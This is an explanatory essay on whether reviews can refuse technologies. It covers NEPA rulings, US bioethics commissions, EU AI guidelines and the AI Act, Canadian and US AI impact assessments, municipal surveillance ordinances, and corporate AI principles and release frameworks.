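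Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. She reasoned that the Board had no authority to reject a railway because of what other people would do with its cargo, so studying their actions could not have changed its decision. She relied on a 2004 ruling that an agency writing safety rules for Mexican trucks did not have to study pollution from the trucks, because the President had decided to admit them and the agency could not lawfully stop him.

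The two opinions would have different consequences for a reviewer with broader powers. Sotomayor wrote that the greater an agency's authority to prevent environmental harm, the greater its duty to consider that harm. On her view, if Congress let the Board refuse railways because of the oil they carried, the Board might well have to study the oil. Kavanaugh also relied on the Board's lack of authority, but he treated the fact that the wells and refineries were separate from the railway as a reason in itself to leave them out of the review. Under his opinion, the Board might not have to study them even if it had broader powers.

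Kavanaugh wrote that the objections to the railway "may or may not be persuasive", and that people should raise them through politics. The 1978 commission on research ethics divided responsibility in a similar way when it left wider consequences to university leaders. This division works only if some political body takes up the question, and neither NEPA nor the ruling ensures that one will.

### How a statement of purpose can defeat the no-build option

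The agency compares alternatives, including no action, against a purpose it wrote itself, often after seeing an applicant's plan. The no-action alternative is therefore a weak test of whether a project is warranted.

In the late 1980s, the port authority in Toledo, Ohio, wanted to expand a local airport as a hub for an air cargo company. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had to approve the plan, described its purpose as helping to launch a new cargo hub in Toledo and thereby supporting the local economy. Neither doing nothing nor building a hub in another city could serve that purpose. The agency examined only two options in depth, expanding the airport and doing nothing. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the D.C. Circuit warned agencies against defining their goals so narrowly that only one option could meet them, but it accepted the agency's choice of alternatives.

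If the purpose had been to move freight across the Midwest with as little noise and pollution as possible, other airports could have competed, and doing nothing might have been the best option if existing hubs had room, even though the facts about Toledo would have been the same. The hypothetical benefits agency could similarly exclude alternatives by stating that its purpose is "to give every claim a risk score". A clearer form and a few more caseworkers might prevent as much fraud, but they would not meet that purpose because they would produce no scores.

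An agency can have good reasons to define a project's purpose narrowly. If it has received an application to expand one airport, it can't order the company to build somewhere else, and studying every way of moving freight would take a lot of work. The Forest Service's wording at Sandy Butte was a reasonable compromise. It covered one mountain and one kind of recreation, but it was meant to help officials decide whether to issue a permit, and refusing the permit would also have served that purpose.

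In 2023, Congress wrote the link between purpose and alternatives into NEPA. Agencies must now consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". The amendment keeps the no-action alternative and requires agencies to analyze any environmental harm that inaction would cause. This is sensible, since refusing a wind farm may keep a coal plant running. But the no-action alternative will usually fail if it must also meet the proposal's purpose.

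The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, has gone further. Its proposed rule, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, reports that the commissioners approved a staff recommendation to focus purpose statements on the agency's own action, typically issuing a licence. If a company wants a reactor to power a data centre, and the stated purpose is to supply the electricity, then a solar farm with batteries, a more efficient building or a smaller data centre could be an alternative. But if the purpose is to issue a licence, refusing one doesn't meet it, so that option is rejected before anyone has compared the effects. The Commission could avoid this by defining the purpose as deciding whether to issue a licence.

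The proposal would also limit the effects the Commission considers, for both the reactor and the no-action alternative, to those it has authority to regulate, which are mainly radiological. If the reactor would warm a river and kill its fish, the comparison would not count saving the fish as a benefit of refusing the licence.

In 1971 the D.C. Circuit told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor that NEPA no longer allowed it to disregard environmental damage unrelated to radiation. The commission now cites *Seven County* and other rulings for the principle that an agency need not study what it cannot act on. To show that its authority is limited to radiation, it relies partly on a 1969 court decision that predates NEPA. The disagreement is about whether NEPA itself gave agencies a reason to refuse projects, as Judge Wright's 1971 opinion suggested, or whether that reason must come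 from their other laws.

None of these rulings includes a figure for how often agencies choose no action. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because an applicant who expects a refusal may withdraw or redesign the project, and an agency that rejects one application may approve a similar one the next year.

### Laws that do set a test

Other environmental laws restrict what agencies may approve, and the Supreme Court mentioned two of them in a footnote to *Robertson*. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that its action is not likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species, which would not include a herd of common deer. Under a transport law, the Secretary of Transportation may approve a project that uses public parkland only if there is "no prudent and feasible alternative" and the project includes all possible planning to minimise harm.

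Both tests have force because they are narrow. An official can find that a road would destroy the last habitat of a fish without deciding whether the region needs the road. The parkland test comes closer to the question of whether the road is warranted, because the official has to look for a way to avoid using the park. But a highway that avoids every park and endangered species passes both tests even if it serves no purpose.

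California's equivalent of NEPA, the California Environmental Quality Act, applies a more general test. State and local agencies may not approve a project with significant environmental effects if feasible alternatives or mitigation measures would substantially reduce those effects. If serious harm would remain, the agency can still approve the project but must state in writing which specific benefits outweigh the harm and support its reasons with evidence.

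If the California rule had applied to Sandy Butte, officials would have had to adopt feasible measures within their control to protect the deer, and to explain why skiing was worth any serious harm that remained. They could still have approved the resort, because the rule leaves the final judgment to them.

Canadian law requires that judgment directly. Under the Impact Assessment Act of 2019, reviewers consider a designated project's purpose, the need for it and the alternatives. The responsible minister or the cabinet then decides whether the project is in the public interest, and a refusal stops it. In 2023, Canada's Supreme Court found that much of the scheme reached too far into provincial matters. Parliament amended it in 2024 to focus on significant harm in areas of federal responsibility and whether the public interest justifies that harm.

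This shows that a legislature can write a go/no-go judgment into environmental law. Elected politicians make the judgment after specialists have reported, which answers the objection that a committee of experts should not decide what a country needs. Politicians may still approve a bad project because it is popular, or refuse a good one before an election. The 2023 ruling also showed a limit that any broad review may face, since a government can refuse a project only on grounds that its constitution lets it consider.

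### Data centres for AI

Environmental law applies more easily to data centres than to other parts of the AI industry, because data centres use land, water and a great deal of electricity. But many do not need the federal approval or funding that would bring them under NEPA. A private data centre on private land mainly needs permits from state and local authorities.

Federal policy in 2025 aimed to keep more data centres out of full environmental review. In July, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help large data centres and the infrastructure serving them, and to work with the White House Council on Environmental Quality on new ones. The order also created a presumption that federal financial help covering less than half of a project's cost does not make it a major federal action.

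Power projects for data centres may also receive lighter review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission directed its staff to consider categorical exclusions for licensing microreactors, renewing some existing licences and letting reactors increase their output, among other actions. It did not limit this instruction to reactors that serve data centres.

Some federal reviews will remain. In 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its own sites for AI data centres, and leasing federal land can trigger NEPA. A review might cover the water a data centre uses, the habitat it replaces and the exhaust from its generators. If a developer builds a gas plant next door at the same time, the agency may have to decide whether the two are a single project, a question *Seven County* describes as a possible grey area.

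NEPA does not require the agency to judge what the computers are for. A statement has to describe the project's purpose, but "to provide computing capacity for AI" would probably be enough. The model that a company trains there may later help doctors, write advertisements or score benefit claimants. Other people will decide how to use it, in other places and often years later, so an agency could rely on *Seven County* to treat those decisions as separate from the project. Even if the agency wanted to consider them, it could not forecast them well from a building plan. The executive order does take some account of what the computing is for, because it defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. It uses that definition to decide which projects get faster treatment.

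Local politicians can have more freedom to refuse a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring Project Blue, a large data centre complex, into the city, after residents objected to its demand for water and power, among other things. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, so the council's vote did not settle the matter for the wider region, whose residents share much of the same water and electricity supply.

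### Influence and delay

NEPA can't make an agency refuse a bad project, but it may still improve projects indirectly. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court thought the Act's procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". Officials learn about harm before they have committed money, and the public can comment on a draft. Other authorities can also learn from a published study that they may need to act. For example, the county learned from the Sandy Butte study that it would need to control stoves and regulate building on the deer's winter range.

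The record of that case gives this view some support. The forester chose a resort for 8,200 skiers rather than 10,500 and ordered work on mitigation. But he might have preferred the smaller resort anyway, and much of the mitigation depended on local governments he did not control. Finding out what the statement changed would require comparing similar projects with and without such statements.

Critics say the Act mainly gives opponents a way to obstruct projects. Schiff and Yates argue that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer statements, and that fewer projects reached even "the starting line". It said data centres were among the things that had become fewer and more expensive, and noted that opponents had also used the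 Act against wind and solar farms. Dobkin (2025) likewise attributes longer reviews and higher compliance costs to litigation.

An article published by Bloomberg Law attributes a 17-year delay at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska to NEPA reviews and litigation. Its writers had represented mining interests, two of them in *Seven County* itself, and a single mine can't show what usually happens. The delay to the apartments on Manhattan's West Side is better documented. According to *NEPA, Tipping and the Siting of Low-Income Public Housing*, an injunction blocked the tower from 1975 until the Supreme Court's ruling in 1980, and the dispute produced six court decisions in almost six years. HUD was then free to proceed as planned, but low-income tenants had waited years for their homes.

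The two accounts are compatible, because the threat of delay is one reason agencies and developers listen to objections. But delay is a poor substitute for deciding whether a project is warranted. It hurts a developer who is short of money more than a rich one, whatever the merits of their projects. It also encourages opponents to look for gaps in a document when their real objection is to the project. The railway's opponents wanted the oil to stay in the ground more than they wanted a better chapter on refineries. *Seven County* limits such challenges, which should reduce delay but also weakens one of the few reasons agencies had to take objections to the project itself seriously.

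## How bioethics commissions moved from ends to means

The Supreme Court told the Utah railway's opponents to take their case to politics. In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans argues that US national ethics commissions helped to close down public debate about what a technology is for, even though they have no permits to issue and their members can discuss most of what they think matters. The United States has had several of these commissions since 1974, starting with the one that wrote the clause on long-range effects for IRBs. Evans's case study is human genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of people's genes.

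### Thick and thin debate

The argument rests on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between substantive and formal rationality. According to Evans's definitions, quoted in Ritola's 2003 review of *Playing God?*, people show substantive rationality when they ask whether an action fits their ultimate ends or values, and so debate ends and means together. They show formal rationality when they take the ends as given and look for the most effective means. Evans calls debate that includes the ends "thick" and debate about means alone "thin".

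In a thin debate about the invented benefits agency, participants would assume that the agency should catch fraud with as few needless investigations as possible, and ask whether a model or a caseworker does this better. In a thick debate, they would also ask what benefits are for, and whether an agency that exists to support people should treat each of them as a suspect. Participants in a thin debate could still reject the model if it worked poorly, but they could not object that the agency is pursuing the wrong goal.

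Evans divided writing on human genetic engineering from the 1950s to 1995 into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications. He traced whose arguments were influential, and when that changed, by analysing which authors other writers cited.

At first, scientists argued openly about ends. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted to improve humanity by offering women sperm from outstanding men, according to the President's Commission's *Splicing Life* (1982), a government report that John H. Evans later criticised. In the mid-1960s, theologians challenged such ambitions and raised public concern, and legislators began to consider limits on some research. According to *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (Wolpe, 2003), scientists responded by narrowing their stated goal to the relief of suffering and by channelling the debate into advisory commissions, which had little power over them.

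The commissions advised officials who had to defend their decisions to people with different religious beliefs or none. This favoured principlism, which judges cases by four principles: respecting people's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Evans (2000), in *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, connects its appeal to a Western view that people far removed from a public decision should be able to understand and verify it. An official can document that patients consented and that the likely benefits exceeded the risks much more easily than that a treatment respects the proper limits of human ambition. In Evans's account, the four principles became a short list of fixed ends, and a new profession of bioethicists developed to apply them.

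Evans rejects two rival explanations, the spread of democracy and a long historical drift towards formal rationality. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because if particular people narrowed the debate to protect their interests, others could broaden it again.

### What happened to a letter about playing God

*Splicing Life* began with a complaint about the ends of genetic engineering. In June 1980, days after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, the leaders of three national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organizations wrote that genetic engineering had brought "a new era of fundamental danger". They asked who would decide how to serve human good once companies could design new forms of life, and they warned of people who "would play God". A commission Congress had created to study ethical problems in medicine took up their complaint at the urging of the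 president's science adviser.

The commissioners asked the three bodies for religious scholars who could explain the objection. None of these scholars thought gene splicing was wrong in itself, and all of them thought people had a duty to use their powers over nature for human benefit. The commissioners then considered whether "playing God" meant interfering with nature or crossing the line between species. They noted that prescribing glasses also interferes with nature, and that farmers had already crossed the species line by breeding mules. In their view, the phrase then amounted to a warning that people might not foresee the consequences of gene splicing or be wise enough to cope with them.

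Evans describes this change from asking whether people should have a power to asking what might happen when they used it. The President's Commission found no current or planned form of genetic engineering to be intrinsically wrong, and dealt with the option of abandoning the field in two paragraphs. It argued that a ban would deprive humanity of great benefits and that researchers and investors would probably move to other countries.

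The report gives an example of such a move. An institutional review board at the University of California, Los Angeles, had refused to let a physician attempt gene therapy until there was more evidence from animals. In 1980 the physician tried it anyway, on one patient from Israel and another from Italy, with no apparent benefit or harm. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the physician, later withdrew some of the money, and the board's refusal gave it grounds to do so.

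*Splicing Life* discusses ends more than Evans's argument might lead a reader to expect. The commissioners acknowledged that weighing risks against benefits "makes little sense" when people object to an act itself rather than to its results. They asked what would become of equal opportunity if parents could buy intelligence for their children, and whether someone might breed partly human creatures to serve as slaves. They worried that employers would alter workers' genes to help them withstand dangerous chemicals instead of removing the chemicals. They also wrote that scientists had no special expertise in deciding which risks were acceptable, and one of the oversight bodies they suggested could have had a majority of non-scientists.

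But the commissioners presented these questions about ends as topics for a continuing conversation, not as grounds for refusing anything. In a footnote, they left the final balancing of values to elected officials.

### Is a thin debate a fair one?

Wolpe admired the book but thought Evans had defined bioethicists too conveniently. Evans excluded people who argued about ultimate ends, even Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most of the profession regards as founders. If Wolpe is right, the finding that bioethicists argue about means is partly true by definition. This weakens Evans's claims about the profession more than his claims about commissions, whose reports anyone can read. Wolpe also pointed out that the early commissions' language differed little from that of older codes on medical research, such as the Nuremberg Code, so the commissions may not have invented thin argument.

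Ritola objects to the concepts. People who judge actions only by their consequences can still disagree about which consequences are worth having, yet Evans sometimes writes as if arguing about consequences meant taking ends for granted. Ritola adds that nobody has supplied a workable meaning for "playing God", since on some readings people do it every day and on others they never could. On this view, the commissioners were doing ordinary philosophical work when they analyzed the phrase, and the religious leaders had not given them the argument they needed, only a slogan.

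The *Journal of the Society of Christian Ethics* published *Playing God?* (Berkman, Hauerwas and colleagues, 2004), a symposium on the book. In it, Evans replied to four scholars, including James Childress, who had developed the four principles with Tom Beauchamp, and Gilbert Meilaender, who by then was serving on a commission with a very different approach.

Even if Evans is right about the history, thin debate may be fairer. Wolpe suggests that in a liberal democracy people should discuss ultimate ends in newspapers, in places of worship and around watercoolers, and that presidential commissions should probably avoid them. Commissioners are unelected. Citizens who disagree deeply about the purpose of human life can still agree that patients should know the risks of a treatment. If a commission chose among these citizens' values, it would be telling some of them, on the government's behalf,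 that they were wrong.

Fixed ends are not neutral either. If a commission takes the relief of suffering and the freedom to choose as its ends, anyone who fears a society in which parents design their children has to show that somebody will be injured or coerced. Informal discussion can't stop a project. In *Squelching moral debate*, a favourable review, Lammers (2002) observes that legislators refer such issues to commissions because they fear getting caught up in them and doubt their own expertise. But the President's Commission referred the balancing of values to legislators. While each waits for the other, the research continues and is in effect treated as warranted.

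Thin debate is therefore a fair way to settle how people should carry out an activity that the public has already accepted, such as testing a new drug, but a poor way to find out whether the public accepts an activity. Legislators can answer that question themselves and then give officials a test to apply, as Norway did when it required officials to consider whether a genetically modified organism would benefit society.

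### A council that argued about ends

In 2001 President George W. Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics, first chaired by Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher. In his order, Bush asked the Council for "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of new biology and did not require its members to agree. At its first meeting, in January 2002, the Council spent a session discussing a short story by Nathaniel Hawthorne in which a scientist kills his wife by trying to remove her birthmark. Its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* considered whether people should want better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls, and recommended no policies.

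Critics accused the Council of partisanship from the start. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called it "a council of clones", stacked with conservatives who shared Kass's views. Meilaender, a member throughout, defends it in The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public* by pointing to how deeply its members disagreed. In 2002 they considered whether scientists should be allowed to clone human embryos for research. Ten members supported a moratorium, and seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. Three of the ten joined the seven in opposing a permanent ban, so a majority was against it. Fourteen members added personal statements.

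The vote refutes the charge that the members all thought alike. But the journalist Ronald Bailey had studied their writings and predicted a vote of 10 to 8 against research cloning. If an outsider could predict the result so closely from the list of members, the president who chose them had considerable influence over it. In 2004 the White House replaced two of the seven members who had wanted research cloning to proceed, the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, which made the accusation harder to dismiss.

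The Council changed little in policy. Bush had settled which embryonic stem cell research the government would fund in the same speech that announced the Council, and Congress never enacted the moratorium. Although the Council was known for arguing about ends, it influenced policy most directly by proposing alternative means. In 2005 it examined four ways of obtaining versatile stem cells without destroying embryos, and in 2007 Bush ordered the health department to support research into such methods and take the Council's suggestions into account.

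President Barack Obama revoked that order in March 2009. In June the White House dismissed the Council a few months before its term expired, and a spokesman said the new administration wanted "practical policy options". Meilaender thinks this undervalues a body whose purpose was to help citizens and politicians understand what they disagreed about. That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves someone else to decide whether to proceed, just as *Splicing Life* did. The Council shows that a public body can debate ends and still function. It also shows that people will distrust the result if one politician chooses the members, and that such a body may decide no more than one that debates only means.

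### Red lines in Europe

Something similar happened when the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that the group had initially asked him and Urs Bergmann, a developer at the online retailer Zalando, to identify uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, AI systems that conceal what they are, and research on autonomous weapons.

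The final guidelines, published in April 2019, do not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They refer to tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger blamed the group's industry members for the change. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, singled out the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their associations, and only four as experts in ethics.

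This account comes mainly from people who lost the argument, but it is easy to check that the words are missing from the guidelines. Pressure to narrow the text also came from outside industry. Two academic ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks such as conscious or superintelligent machines, and the group reduced the section to a footnote.

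In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) noted that there can be situations in which no trade-off is ethically acceptable. Under the guidelines, developers should not then proceed with the system in that form. The guidelines thus still allowed for refusal, but left developers to judge their own products. Because the guidelines were voluntary, the red lines would not have bound anyone either, but they would have given legislators a list to start from. The group itself recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals two months later, and the EU's AI Act eventually prohibited some of the uses on Metzinger's list, within limits.

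*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark published the same year, found a similar gap in seven other statements on AI ethics. Organisations including OpenAI, the police equipment maker Axon, and a partnership of large technology companies issued the statements between December 2015 and May 2018. Greene coded each one for the problems it described, the people it presented as experts and the solutions it offered, and Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the themes. One recurring theme was "better building", and the statements presented design as the main place for ethical scrutiny. They gave "little sense" that anyone could limit or constrain AI.

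Seven prominent documents are a small sample, and the coding depends on the researchers' judgment. A statement of values also does not show which projects an organisation would refuse to build. But the study suggests that debate can become thin even when no government needs neutral advice, the cause Evans emphasised. Greene and colleagues suspect that AI companies' involvement played a part.

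## What AI reviews can refuse today, in law and inside companies

The European Commission's experts left the red lines out of their 2019 guidelines, but European legislators later set some of their own in the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act bans a short list of uses, sets conditions for a longer list that it calls high-risk, and leaves most other systems largely alone. A model that a European benefits agency used to score claimants would probably count as high-risk.

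### What Europe bans outright

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. It prohibits using AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, and building a facial recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans software that infers people's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data such as their faces, so an employer could not lawfully use the kind of algorithm that Wang and Kosinski trained at Stanford. But the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it would not have stopped their study.

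With these bans, the European Parliament and the member states' governments settled the question of warrant themselves for whole classes of use. The officials who enforce a ban mostly have to decide whether a product fits the description. This makes the law predictable, but a use that narrowly misses the description isn't banned. The ban on social scoring, for example, applies only if a score leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or unrelated to the setting the data came from. It might cover a fraud score based on claimants' social media posts, but it probably wouldn't cover a score based on claim records and used only to choose which claims to check.

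The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the list of banned AI systems to include those that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

The amendment bans companies from supplying a system whose intended purpose is to produce this material, such as a "nudification" app, whatever safeguards they add. Supplying a system with other purposes, such as a general image generator, is illegal only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards against them. Those safeguards might include cleaning the training data, refusing requests and filtering the output.

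### High-risk systems

The high-risk list includes AI that employers use to choose among job applicants, that banks use to judge creditworthiness, and that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most systems on the list, including those for benefits, the provider does the check itself and no outside body has to agree.

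The provider must also reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Act sets no numerical threshold and does not require the provider to show that anybody needs the system. The benefits agency's model can pass if it is accurate, well documented and supervised by trained staff, even if a clearer form would have prevented as much fraud.

Regulators can refuse a system later. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. They can also act against a compliant system that still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under this second power, a regulator could argue that profiling every claimant in itself violates their rights. But the Act directs the regulator to have the risk removed, so a provider who can redesign the system can usually keep it.

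None of this applies yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement bodies. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits agency introduces its model in January 2027, it may not have to comply for three and a half years.

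### Impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire or report in which an organisation describes a system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards, usually before using the system. Early advocates modelled it on environmental impact statements, and it shares some of their limits, since the organisation that wants the system normally writes the assessment.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires an impact assessment focused on fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some other users of high-risk systems, such as banks that score borrowers. They must say how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, how staff will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. Article 27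 does not require them to discuss alternatives. The organisation then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, as the European Commission's *Article 27* explains, but does not have to wait for permission.

The duty will begin in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. The 2026 amendments let organisations reuse parts of a data protection assessment to meet it, but did not add a test that a system could fail.

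Individual EU countries may be able to let an authority refuse a public body's use of an AI system. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, and that national authorities may examine public bodies' plans more strictly before deployment. The Act's duties for providers, by contrast, are the same across the EU so that products can circulate freely. On this reading, the Netherlands could not keep a compliant fraud-detection model off the market, but it could let an authority stop Dutch cities from using one.

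Data protection law already has a more demanding test. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess any planned use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purposes. Judging necessity involves considering alternatives, because a more intrusive method is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would achieve the same purpose.

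A French case shows that this test can lead to a refusal. The region around Marseille and Nice wanted to try facial recognition at the entrances of two secondary schools, using only pupils who had agreed to take part. It sent its impact assessment to the national data protection authority, the CNIL, which replied in October 2019 that the plan would be unlawful because staff could control entry with badges. This objection applied regardless of how accurate the cameras were. In February 2020, a court in Marseille annulled the region's decision to run the trial.

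But the test takes the purpose largely as given. The purpose must be legitimate, and a public body needs a basis in law, but within those limits the organisation can word the purpose so that no alternative would meet it, as in the Toledo airport case.

The data protection authority may also never see the plan, because Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult it only if the organisation's own assessment finds that the risk would still be high after mitigation. Once consulted, the authority has eight weeks to advise, or 14 in complex cases, and can ban the processing if it would break the law. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but in August 2026 they were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

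### Canada's score and Washington's checklist

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It therefore covers models that only give advice, and the benefits agency would have to complete the government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result.

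Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that adds up points for risk and places a system at one of four levels. At level I, a decision's effects are minor and easily reversed, while at level IV they may be permanent. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review, explanations and human involvement. The questionnaire also covers the option of not building the system, more directly than Article 27 of the EU AI Act does. Departments must state whether they considered a process without automation, why they preferred automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system.

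No answer to these questions automatically leads to refusal. The score determines which safeguards a department needs and who must approve the system. Level III systems need approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The directive sets no criteria for when the ministers should refuse, so they could reject a system because they thought the country did not need it.

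Mitigation can keep a system from reaching ministers. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation may reduce its risk score by 15%. Level IV begins at 76% of the maximum risk score, so a system with a risk score of 80% would drop to level III, and a civil servant would decide instead of ministers. This is reasonable if the safeguards make the system less dangerous, but they do not change whether the government should be automating the decision, which is the question that most needs a politician.

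U.S. federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency could try to exclude a fraud score from this definition by arguing that the principal basis for each decision is its caseworkers' judgment, not the score.

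Agencies had until April 2026 to test their high-impact systems, train the staff who use them, write impact assessments and give people a way to appeal, among other requirements. An agency must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer may grant one if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

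The impact assessment must state the expected benefits, the costs and the possible effects on civil rights, but the memorandum sets no rule for weighing them. Its predecessor, issued under President Biden in March 2024, barred agencies from using an AI system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. Agencies did the weighing themselves, so the older rule might have stopped few projects, but it made a poor balance a reason to refuse. In December 2025, memorandum M-26-04 added conditions for buying large language models, chiefly that they be truthful and ideologically neutral. These conditions also concern what kind of model an agency buys, not whether it needs one.

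### Councils that vote on surveillance

Some American cities have gone further than the federal government. More than 20 local governments have passed ordinances requiring city departments to get the elected council's approval for surveillance technology, starting with Santa Clara County, California, in 2016. In the stricter cities, a department needs a vote before it applies for money, buys the technology or uses what it already has in a new way.

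Oakland's ordinance comes close to fully testing whether a technology is warranted. The department proposing the technology publishes a report on its purpose, cost and effects, and a citizens' privacy commission recommends approval, changes or rejection. The council may then approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less harmful alternative would be as effective. Amsterdam's council had no comparable process, and learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start.

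An ordinance guarantees that the council will vote, but not that it will consider the technology carefully. The department that wants the technology writes the report, and council members may approve it because voters are worried about crime. That is a legitimate reason in a democracy, though the people under surveillance may be a minority of the voters. Voters can also weaken the ordinance itself, as San Francisco's did in March 2024 when they passed Proposition E. It lets the police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the city's elected board. By then the board is deciding whether to take away a tool that officers already use.

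The ordinances are also limited to technology that counts as surveillance. That plainly includes cameras, number-plate readers and phone trackers, but it might not include a fraud model that uses a benefits agency's own files, even if the model affects people more than a camera on their street would.

### A company's board and a company's promise

Companies can refuse a project for any reason, since they don't need legal permission not to build a product, and they can later reverse that decision.

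Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 with members from universities, civil liberties groups and police forces. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. Before Axon had such a product to sell, the board used its broad mandate to answer whether one should exist.

Three years later the board considered a drone armed with a Taser and voted eight to four against even a limited trial with police. A few weeks afterwards, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Smith then paused the project.

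The board had no power to stop Smith. Its members could embarrass the company by leaving, but only once. Smith's side deserves some weight, because he was responding to a massacre and a company's owners have more of a claim to direct its research than a panel of unelected outsiders. The earlier refusal did not last either, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition.

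Google made a more general promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

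Google removed the list in February 2025. Its new principles kept a promise to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. An employee who objected to a weapons contract could previously point to one line in the list, but would now have to convince the managers who wanted the contract that its benefits did not substantially outweigh its risks.

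### Release reviews at OpenAI

The companies that build the most capable general models now review each one before release, mainly for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy Californian and European rules, deals with severe harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

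OpenAI staff test whether a model has reached one of three tiers for each of these risks except manipulation, which the company thinks it may handle better by monitoring models after release. In biology, for example, a tier 2 model could help a novice create a known biological threat, while a tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a higher tier when the evidence could not rule that out. The company then considers how much risk would remain with its safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model unless added safeguards reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

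A model can therefore reach an alarming tier and still be eligible for release. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a related policy, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for its release.

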